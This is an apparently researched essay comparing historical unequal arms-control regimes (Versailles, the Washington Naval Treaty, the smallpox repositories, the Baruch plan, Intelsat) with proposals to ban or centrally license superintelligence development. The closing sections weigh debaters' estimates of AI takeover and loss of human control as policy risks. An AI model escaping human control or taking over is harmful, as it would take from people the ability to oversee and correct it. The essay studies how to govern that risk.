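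## What happened to other regimes that licensed a few holders?

The NPT has lasted more than fifty years even though the nuclear powers have kept few of their disarmament promises. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles disarmed Germany, and the Washington Naval Treaty gave Japan a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain. These unequal limits each lasted only about fifteen years. Since the 1980s, only one American and one Russian laboratory have been authorised to keep stocks of smallpox virus.

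| | Versailles, 1919 | Washington, 1922 | Smallpox virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was exempt | Every state except Germany and its defeated allies | No one entirely, but the United States and Britain had the highest limits | One American and one Russian laboratory |
| Why | Germany had lost, and the Allies blamed it for the arms race | They already had the largest fleets | Safekeeping at first, then research |
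| What the others got | A hope of general arms limits, with no date | American cuts and a freeze on Pacific bases | A promise to destroy the virus, and research results |
| Who checked | Allied officers, until 1927 | No inspectors | World Health Organization (WHO) teams |
| How it ended | Germany restored conscription in 1935 | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired in 1936 | It continues, with a review due by 2029 |

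### Germany's disarmament

The Treaty of Versailles reversed the usual design by denying one great power what nearly every other state could keep. It limited the German army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and dissolved the general staff. Germany could not conscript soldiers or have tanks, military aircraft or submarines.

Germany was to disarm to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations", according to the opening words of these clauses in Harvard Law School's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919). According to the US State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, German diplomats offered to give up conscription if Germany could join the League of Nations as an equal and other states gave up conscription within two years. The Allies refused the deadline. They replied that German disarmament was one of the "first steps" towards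 general limits, but that Germany had to disarm first and unconditionally because it had forced the growth of armaments.

In the 1920s the German army broke the treaty by secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. The other powers did not open a general disarmament conference until February 1932, twelve years after the treaty came into force. Germany demanded equal rights there, meaning that the others would either accept limits like its own or let it rearm. In September it refused to take further part until they agreed.

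On 11 December 1932 the United States, Britain, France and Italy joined Germany in declaring that Germany should have equality of rights within a system that gave security to all nations. Germany could read this as recognition of its equality, and France could still insist on security first. The declaration gave no troop numbers or date, but it brought Germany back to the disarmament conference.

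Hitler became chancellor seven weeks later. In March 1933 Britain finally proposed figures, including 200,000 soldiers each for Germany and France in Europe. On 14 October the British foreign secretary presented a revised plan, which would have kept Germany under supervision for about four years before the heavily armed states began to disarm. Germany left the conference that day and announced that it would also leave the League, saying that the others had denied it equality. In March 1935 it restored conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. The League's Council condemned this, with only Denmark abstaining, and Germany called the resolution "an attempt at a new discrimination".

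Equal treatment would almost certainly not have satisfied Hitler. On 3 February 1933, four days after taking office, he told his senior commanders in private that he meant to rearm and perhaps conquer territory in the east. He was also willing to accept an unequal limit when it suited him. In June 1935 he signed an agreement with Britain that capped the German fleet at 35 per cent of the British one, because it let him build far more ships than Versailles had.

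But earlier German governments had also demanded equality, so Nazism can't explain that demand. In 1932, before Hitler came to power, the army was planning a wartime force of 21 divisions. The broken promise gave any German government a popular reason to rearm. It also weakened enforcement, since by the 1930s many people in Britain thought the terms unfair and did not want to risk a war over them. Tannenwald fears something similar for the NPT, though in the German case the doubts that mattered were in Britain, which the limits did not bind.

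Germany had also never freely accepted the bargain. In the participation condition, K (the penalty for refusing) was very large in 1919 because the Allies were threatening to resume the war. K fell as Allied troops went home, and the last of them left the Rhineland in 1930. The treaty had done little to restrain Germany's neighbours and had given Germany little outside help, so Germany had few reasons to comply once the threat had faded.

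### The Washington ratio

Japan did negotiate its limits. The treaty (FCDO, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Japan could have 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's limit was 60 per cent of the American one, so people called the arrangement 5:5:3. No single ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The parties abandoned their existing building programmes and could add only replacements.

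Japan had good reasons to accept. It began the talks with 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States but only 18 per cent of the American GDP, according to Wikipedia's article *Washington Naval Treaty*. Without a treaty, the Americans could have kept building long after Japan ran out of money. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, saw that limiting his own fleet would also bring cuts to the American one, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The American secretary of state had opened the conference by offering to scrap thirty capital ships, some still under construction.

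Japan also obtained Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases in specified Pacific territories (the text is reproduced on a page in the National Library of New Zealand). The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, though the freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet sailing to fight Japan would have to cross thousands of miles of ocean without a major base at the other end. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, this made Japan the dominant military power in the western Pacific.

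Many Japanese officers still thought 60 per cent was too little. Their planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about 50 per cent larger than the defending fleet to win. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the American advantage would be 1/0.7, or 1.43 to 1, which was slightly too small. At 60 per cent it would be 1/0.6, or 1.67 to 1, which was enough. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval aide, wanted 70 per cent, but Katō Tomosaburō overruled him.

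The dispute returned in 1930, when a conference in London extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan was allowed about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Its combined share across these classes was just under 70 per cent, very close to what its navy had demanded. But opponents objected to the heavy cruiser limit and accused Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi of infringing the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the next year.

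In 1931 the American codebreaker Herbert Yardley published a book revealing that his office had read Tokyo's messages during the Washington talks. The Americans had known that Japan would settle for 60 per cent, so the figure, already seen as an insult, now also looked like the result of a trick. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced out many of the senior officers who supported the treaties.

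Japan then demanded a common upper limit for all the main naval powers, and the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. It did not have to give a reason. Any party could end the treaty on two years' notice once its minimum term of about fourteen years was over (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Japan's notice ended the limits for everyone on 31 December 1936, whereas a withdrawal from the NPT leaves the other members bound.

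Militarism is a strong rival explanation for Japan's decision. The army seized Manchuria in September 1931, naval officers murdered another prime minister in May 1932, and Japan announced its departure from the League in 1933. The 60 per cent limit on battleships had not changed since 1922, and civilian governments had tolerated it for most of that time. France and Italy had much lower limits, and France resented having the same limit as Italy, but neither country gave notice.

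Strategy mattered too. The United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed, so Japan's position was better than it would have been at the treaty ratio. In March 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the limits, which threatened that advantage.

Still, the ratio helped the militarists gain power. Most voters could not judge arguments about gun ranges or fuel, but anyone could see that three was less than five. Officers who wanted more ships or less civilian control could therefore present their demands as a defence of national honour. The fixed ratio also left Japan no way to earn a higher rank through growth or good conduct. The most plausible account is that expansionist politics caused the withdrawal and the unequal ratio helped win support for it.

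Leaving the naval treaties did not give Japan equality. By late 1941 it had about 70 per cent of American naval strength, and its planners expected American construction to reduce this to about 30 per cent by 1944. Katō Tomosaburō had been right that an unrestricted arms race would be worse for Japan than an insulting limit.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

Many laboratories still held the smallpox virus when WHO recorded the last natural case in 1977. According to The Independent, they destroyed their samples or handed them over. By the mid-1980s, WHO had gathered all known stocks in two places for safety and security. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia. No other laboratory can qualify, so this is an exemption by status. Unlike the atomic energy authority proposed in 1946, which would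 have owned dangerous plants, WHO does not own the laboratories.

No treaty created this arrangement. It depends on resolutions of the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, and on recommendations that governments should write into national rules. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) sets out the main ones:

- Scientists may work with live virus only at the two laboratories and only with WHO's permission.
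- No other laboratory may hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome.
- Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to make live virus from DNA.

The two laboratories were originally meant to keep the smallpox virus only temporarily. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reported that in September 1994 a ten-member WHO committee agreed unanimously that the danger of an accident or a biological attack outweighed the value of research. The Assembly then set a date for destroying the virus, but has kept postponing it ever since.

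| Assembly | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them temporarily, until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them longer for research, with no fixed date |
| 2007 | Review the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Destroy them eventually, but agree a date only when crucial research allows |
| 2016 | Discuss the question again in 2019 |
| 2024 | Keep them, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

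In the 1999 decision, reported in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001), the World Health Assembly set a deadline for destroying the virus stocks and told a new group of experts to work out what research was still necessary. The deadline passed because the research was unfinished. The Assembly then made destruction depend on research results, without defining which results would be enough. Finke found that none of the arms and environmental treaties he surveyed has criteria for when its limits have achieved their purpose and can end. The smallpox exemption instead lacks criteria for when the permission to keep the virus should end.

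**Has the research finished?** That depends on the product. By 2018 most of WHO's expert committee thought that developing safer vaccines required no work with live smallpox virus beyond the studies already approved. Members disagreed about diagnostic tests, and most thought that new antiviral drugs still required live virus. The United States had just approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox, and the committee wanted a second that worked differently. The United States approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021. But WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) records that in 2024 the committee recommended developing still more antivirals.

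There were medical reasons for what looks like a moving goal. Brincidofovir has serious side effects, and doctors have found rare cases of resistance to tecovirimat in patients with mpox, a related disease. The mpox epidemics also gave smallpox research an immediate use it had lacked in the 1990s.

Critics doubt that these benefits require the stocks. In *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, Asher (2026) notes that scientists already have the virus's full genome and can make vaccines without live samples. She also cites a review WHO commissioned in 2010, which found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. In 2012 a coalition of health and church groups complained that the number of approved projects was growing when it should have been falling towards zero (People's Health Movement, *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*).

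Since then, synthetic biology has changed the debate. In 2016 WHO's committee learned that scientists had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. If someone could build smallpox the same way, destroying the two stocks would no longer guarantee its extinction, and countries might still need drugs against it. Inger Damon and her co-authors made this argument in an article quoted by The Scientist. Damon worked on these viruses at the CDC, one of the two laboratories that benefit from the exemption. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it supports having drugs and vaccines more directly than it supports keeping live virus. An accident could also still release smallpox from the stocks, even if others can make the virus.

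Forgotten samples are a more ordinary problem. In June 2014 workers at an American government facility found old vials outside the authorised store, six of which contained live virus. WHO staff and other witnesses later watched the vials being destroyed.

**Objections from other states.** In 2005 governments reacted with "grave concern" to American plans to engineer the smallpox virus, according to a briefing in the People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*. Tanne (2005) reported in *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* that the Assembly kept the stocks that year and left open the possibility of work on altered fragments. WHO's present rules forbid engineering the virus, so the objectors have limited the research even though they could not end it.

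The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described a "stormy" discussion in 2011 in which the United States and Russia wanted to keep the smallpox virus and others wanted to destroy it. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, also favored destroying it in 2014.

Other members also want a share of the benefits. The Assembly's 2002 resolution asks WHO to make research results and benefits available to all members. According to a WHO report, the committee found that countermeasures had not been distributed fairly among countries during the mpox outbreak that began in 2022. In 2024 member states repeated that everyone should have access to the benefits, but they also wanted the research to continue.

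**WHO can inspect the two smallpox repositories but cannot close them.** The World Health Assembly has asked it to inspect both every two years. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, independent experts carry out the inspections, and WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. The schedule has slipped at least once. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to the Russian laboratory between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years.

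WHO can grant or refuse permission for experiments even though its role is officially advisory, according to Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025). It has much less control over the sites. In its report on a visit to Atlanta (2017), WHO leaves responsibility for safety with the CDC and asks for an action plan within 30 days. Inspectors also see only the declared stores. Russia probably hides some smallpox virus for military use, according to an American intelligence assessment, and a visit to VECTOR could not rule this out.

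The United States' departure from WHO on 22 January 2026, announced in the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), tested the arrangement. Thomas Frieden, a former head of the CDC, had warned that the Americans would need to be members if they wanted the Russian laboratory inspected. Inspections have not broken down so far. WHO inspected VECTOR in November 2025, while the American withdrawal was under way, and visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026, where it found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

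The smallpox arrangement may have lasted simply because hardly any government wants the virus. In the participation condition, V is close to zero for most states, so they lose little by going without it, and they still gain from having fewer places where it could escape. This is a simpler explanation than that states accept a few licensed holders as long as the purpose is research and outsiders inspect the work. Japan and Germany, by contrast, saw the naval tonnage and the army they were denied as sources of security and prestige. The survival of the smallpox arrangement is therefore weak evidence about how states would treat a similar exemption for something they badly wanted.

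The smallpox case is better evidence about how temporary exemptions become permanent. The holders proposed the studies and argued for more time, while new discoveries kept providing reasons to continue. The holders did not have to act in bad faith for this to happen, and they were not the only people persuaded. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes a committee with members from every WHO region, which now advises by consensus that the two laboratories should keep the virus.

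## Can an international body be the sole possessor?

In March 1946, five American consultants proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Their plan would have barred all governments, including that of the United States, from doing either. The agency would have had much more control than WHO has over the smallpox laboratories, which it inspects but does not own.

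### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The plan is usually named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who supervised it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The other four consultants were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three businessmen. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains that the consultants began by looking for a good inspection system and concluded that inspection alone could not work.

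Since the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, inspectors would have to judge what each state intended to do with its uranium. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as gauges. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research would fail to recognise a new way to make a bomb.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority to carry out all dangerous work itself. They counted an activity as dangerous if it helped in getting the raw material for a weapon, making enough plutonium or enriched uranium, or building the weapon. That covered uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. States and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and generate some nuclear power, under licence from the Authority.

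This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would have been illegal, so nobody would have had to prove what its owner intended.

The Authority would also be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives, because it would need to know more than anyone who might try to evade it. This is the best argument for one lawful possessor instead of a total ban. But it means the exemption has no natural end, since there will always be something new for the enforcers to understand.

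The line between safe and dangerous work depended on "denaturing" the fuel that the Authority would lease to power stations, which meant mixing it with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a skilled state could undo this, and thought it might take two or three years to turn one reactor's fuel into a few weapons. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for lessons about AI, says that history has not borne it out. The consultants had expected about half of all nuclear power to come from the Authority's plants and half from safe ones. Without denaturing, the Authority might have had to run nearly the whole industry.

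Barnard and colleagues wrote that no nation would legally own atomic weapons once the plan was in full operation. But they did not say whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or go to the UN for policing, as some people wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness was probably deliberate. The Authority would have been the sole owner of the ingredients and the plants, but it might or might not have had bombs.

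### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had twelve member states. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), changed the report in several ways. The Authority could now manage dangerous plants without owning them, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that Baruch shifted mining and refining towards private industry.

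His most famous change concerned punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also insisted that the Security Council's permanent members must have "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", because a country that seized a plant might need only twelve months to build a bomb, while one starting from nothing might need several years.

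He also said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working and the penalties were in place. Before that, the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process partway through without losing much.

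The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which preceded Baruch's plan, would also have let the United States go on making bombs at first, and it left the stopping date to later decisions. It proposed that the Authority start with raw materials because everything else depended on controlling them. This order made technical sense, but it also favoured the country that already had the bomb.

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival treaty, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). It reversed the order by putting the ban first, and it required states to destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, responded by listing earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells, according to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal*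 (Papers Past).

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority, as owner | The Authority, as owner or manager | National governments |
| When American bombs go | At a stage to be decided | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months |
| Who punishes violators | Left open | The UN, with no veto | Each state under its own laws, with the Security Council veto kept |

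The Soviet position softened during the autumn. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that his government seemed to oppose all verification, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By February 1947 Gromyko had accepted that a control body could take some decisions by majority vote, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He still rejected international ownership of the plants, wanted the ban before the controls, and insisted on a veto over sanctions.

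The Commission had already voted at the end of December 1946, when ten members approved a report containing Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. This vote took place in the Commission, where no one had a veto, and not in the Security Council, where Zaidi and Dafoe place it. The plan still needed the Council's approval, and the Soviet Union could block it there. OSTI's *International Control*, part of an official American history of the bomb, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

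### Why did it fail?

Each side wanted the other to take the main risk first. A simple inequality shows why the order mattered so much. The Soviet Union would accept the American plan if

sR − C ≥ B

Here R is the value to the Soviet Union of American disarmament, s is the chance that the process gets that far, C is what the Soviet Union would lose by opening its territory and mines at the start, and B is the value of going on with its own bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that R is 10, C is 3 and B is 4. The Soviet Union would then have needed to be at least 70 per cent sure that the United States would eventually disarm. An earlier date for American disarmament might have raised its confidence enough. But if B were 8, even certainty would not have been enough, since joining would have been worth at most 7.

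Historians who blame Soviet determination are in effect saying that B was very high. Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko, who negotiated for Stalin, was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, though he was recalling this forty years later. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected the Americans to do.

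Others put more weight on the American terms. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to cement American dominance. Gromyko complained at the time that the proposals were one-sided and an attempt to secure a monopoly for one country. The American government was demobilising its army quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it feared giving up its atomic deterrent without reliable controls.

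The veto got more attention than it deserved. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, and think Baruch stressed it so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

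Wallace's point does not answer the Soviet worry about who would run the Authority from day to day. In March 1947 Gromyko said that his country could not count on the goodwill of the control body's majority, and that the body might interfere in the Soviet economy, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. His worry was reasonable, since only Poland had joined him in abstaining from the Commission's vote. Keeping the veto over sanctions would not have stopped a hostile majority from deciding where to mine uranium or which reactors to license.

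Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. By mid-1946, they say, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda, which also interested the Soviet Union. The episode is therefore weak evidence against international ownership itself, which was never tried. It is stronger evidence that a state with a monopoly will find it hard to design a transition that its main rival trusts.

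### Does shared ownership remove the inequality?

In its final form, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have applied the same ban to every state. But somebody has to control the international body that is the owner, and the plan left several ways for some states to have more power than others.

**Voting rules** could give some states more control over the Authority than others. The consultants suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee it. If the veto applied, the five permanent members would have a privilege that no other state had. If it did not, whichever bloc had a majority could control the Authority. Requiring support from several blocs might have reduced both problems, but would also have made emergency decisions easier to block.

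The location of the plants mattered just as much, because the consultants knew that the Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it. They thought any UN guard would be little more than a token, so they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs.

This was a clever safeguard, but it protected only states that had plants. By Baruch's estimates, a host country could be a year from a bomb, while a country without a plant was several years away. The international body would have been the sole legal possessor, but in practice it would have created a group of states that could quickly become nuclear powers. The consultants did not say which countries would host plants. Small states would probably have been left out, as they later were under the NPT.

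The balance also relied on the fact that extra nuclear weapons add much less to a state's security once it can reliably retaliate after being attacked, so rough equality between sites may be enough. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI levels off in this way. If they are right, a government that seized a slightly better AI site could gain a lasting advantage over the others.

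Staffing would have favoured the United States for some time. Barnard and colleagues wanted to recruit internationally, giving much weight to nationality and geography. Baruch put proven competence first and asked for international recruitment only "so far as possible". In 1946 most people with experience of making bombs had worked on the American project, so a rule based on competence would have filled many senior posts with Americans or their wartime partners. A strict national quota would have been fairer but might have left the Authority less able to detect cheating.

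The inequality of the transition was supposed to be temporary. The consultants described two American advantages, physical facilities and knowledge, and expected both to disappear over a period of years. They also acknowledged that if the plan collapsed, it had to leave a country such as the United States relatively secure. Other countries would have had no similar assurance until the Authority had built plants on their territory. If the process had stopped early, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned more about other countries' uranium.

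During the NPT negotiations, some West European governments hoped to unite one day and did not want the treaty to stop a united Europe from having nuclear weapons. The United States told its allies that a new federated European state could succeed to the nuclear status of Britain or France, provided it controlled its own defence and the foreign policy connected with it. It also said the treaty would bar the transfer of weapons to a multilateral body that was not a state. Article I bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", which would include a UN authority.

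### Intelsat: a consortium that became more equal

Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in August 1964, shows that a dominant country can share a new technology and later accept less control. Eleven countries signed the first agreement, and the organisation soon built a global network for telephone calls and television. Its members owned the satellites jointly and divided the costs, revenue and votes in the same proportions. According to a newspaper report of his 1947 speech, Gromyko complained that international management of atomic energy would lead to dividing profits by shareholding, which is roughly how Intelsat worked.

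The United States, by far the strongest member, was represented by Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962. Comsat started with 61 per cent of the investment and votes, and it also managed the system. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the total, with every founder giving up the same proportion of its share. Comsat's share could therefore never fall below 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 per cent. This majority let it block any decision, but important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points of support from other members.

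The other members accepted this partly because the terms were explicitly interim. The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, followed by a conference, with the aim of bringing the new terms into force a year later. The negotiations took longer than planned. The permanent agreement opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973.

The new terms were much more equal. Each member's investment share was now based on its use of the system, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board, however much it had invested. Each member government also had one vote in a new assembly. An international director general took over management from Comsat at the end of 1976. The United States remained the largest member but no longer had a majority.

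The date for renegotiation helped, but it was not enough by itself to produce the result. The interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so the United States could have kept its majority for longer by refusing to settle. But a telephone network is more useful when more countries join it, and European governments were developing satellites and rockets of their own, so the United States stood to lose customers and partners if the other countries became too dissatisfied.

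Intelsat was never a sole lawful possessor in the way the Atomic Development Authority would have been. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, and even Intelsat's members could set up separate satellite systems after consulting it. Intelsat's rules did not have to stop anyone from building a satellite in secret.

Most importantly, Intelsat ran a service and did not hold a weapon. A member that seized a ground station would have gained some equipment and lost its international calls, but a government that seized a plutonium plant might have had a bomb within a year. American leaders could give up their majority in Intelsat without risking the country's survival. "Intelsat for AGI", a later proposal, borrows the consortium's structure for advanced AI, which could provide both a valuable service and military power.

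## Who would be exempt from a superintelligence ban?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October and listed supporters as different as Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 70,000 people have signed.

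The sentence leaves open who would enforce the ban, whether anyone could keep working towards superintelligence while it lasted, and whose support counts. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll, conducted only among Americans, in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

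Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected on X that the ban would require a dangerous concentration of power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had signed the Statement, recorded the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball made the argument more fully the next month in a podcast debate with Max Tegmark, the Institute's president (transcript published by the host, Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*).

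### Would a conditional ban need an authorised builder?

Ball's argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. Researchers have to build it, or big parts of it, and study it in a confined setting.
2. The ban would forbid that work until scientists agree that it is safe.
3. The ban could therefore end only if the law let some "specially sanctioned group" do the forbidden research.
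4. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a cartel of governments, which could be dangerous in itself.

This argument works only against a conditional ban, since a permanent one doesn't require anybody to build superintelligence to show that it is safe. Ball wrote that he would have "remained silent" if the Statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he assumed the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. If Ball is right, a ban that lasts until somebody shows superintelligence to be safe can't keep applying equally to everyone, because somebody must be allowed to have superintelligence to produce the evidence.

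One of Ball's critics, a participant called Simeon, denied that anyone has to build a technology to judge its safety, and added that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. In the debate, Tegmark gave the example of a nuclear reactor, which a company may start building only after calculating that it would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can do that calculation because they understand the physics and have run many reactors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a ban, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI model will be able to do before training it. They also expect far tougher control problems to appear only in very capable systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. That supports Ball's view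 that tests on weaker systems leave a lot unknown, but it is also a good reason not to run the test he considers necessary.

Mowshowitz does not think anyone could prove superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other dangers. This standard requires less evidence than proof would, but it leaves open who may gather that evidence.

Tegmark denied that a ban has to create a monopoly. He wants an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines. Any company could build a powerful system if it persuaded independent experts that the harms were small enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, reads it similarly and calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On this reading, the exemption, like the one for protective research in the Chemical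 Weapons Convention, depends on what a developer can demonstrate rather than who it is.

The analogy with medicines is imperfect, though, because a drug company makes a drug and tests it on people before asking to sell it. If an AI regulator worked the same way, companies could build superintelligence before anyone approved it, and the danger may begin as soon as it is built. Tegmark's other comparison, with high-security biology laboratories, fits better because researchers there need permission before they start. Many such laboratories exist, so no one has a monopoly, but each additional laboratory is another place where an accident could happen. Anyone designing such a system therefore has to balance safety against the concentration of power. Simeon complained that Ball's choice gave up more safety and concentrated more power than necessary.

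Ball replied that Tegmark had replaced the ban with a licensing system, which he also disliked. He thought a regulator that had to weigh every kind of harm might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. He also feared that licensing would make it more likely that the few people who controlled the technology would run the state. Tegmark was describing an American regulator, and its licence would not settle whether China or India accepted the licensed company as a lawful builder.

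The blogger Scott Alexander asked why Ball's imagined authority would be worse than doing nothing. Without a ban, power might become just as concentrated. Scher and colleagues think that if a private company built superintelligence, between one and ten people would probably control it. A signatory similarly argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that if someone builds superintelligence without global consensus, everyone shares the risks but not the benefits.

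Much of this disagreement is about how likely a disaster is. Ball put the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance that humans would lose control without government regulation at more than 90 per cent. Suppose an authorised monopoly had a 5 per cent chance of ending in permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as an AI takeover. Both could reason correctly and still disagree. Tegmark should accept the monopoly even if it only cut the risk of losing control from 90 per cent to 80, while Ball should reject it even if it removed the risk completely.

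Ball also objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition might cover systems people want. He gave the example of a model that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a model by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. Tegmark answered that people had called for a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour", and that the Statement was deliberately vague, to build support before experts drafted a law. That is a fair defence of a petition, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to sign a treaty.

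Ball has since announced, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he joined OpenAI, one of the companies that a ban would stop. He still worries about concentrated power. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports his warning that placing AI oversight inside intelligence agencies could restrict access to the best models and threaten civil liberties.

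Alexander also argued that people could agree on the aim first and work out plans later. Several detailed plans now exist, some of them older than the Statement, and most authorise somebody to build superintelligence.

### One laboratory for the world

The simplest version is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task people can. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would impose a moratorium on everyone else. It would work in a highly secure facility, put safety first and share the benefits fairly among the states that signed. Companies could still make narrow AI, which does particular jobs such as reading medical scans.

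This proposal would exempt a single institution, like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Its designers deliberately set aside whether such a moratorium was politically feasible, so the proposal is more useful for understanding what a single lawful builder might look like than how to establish one.

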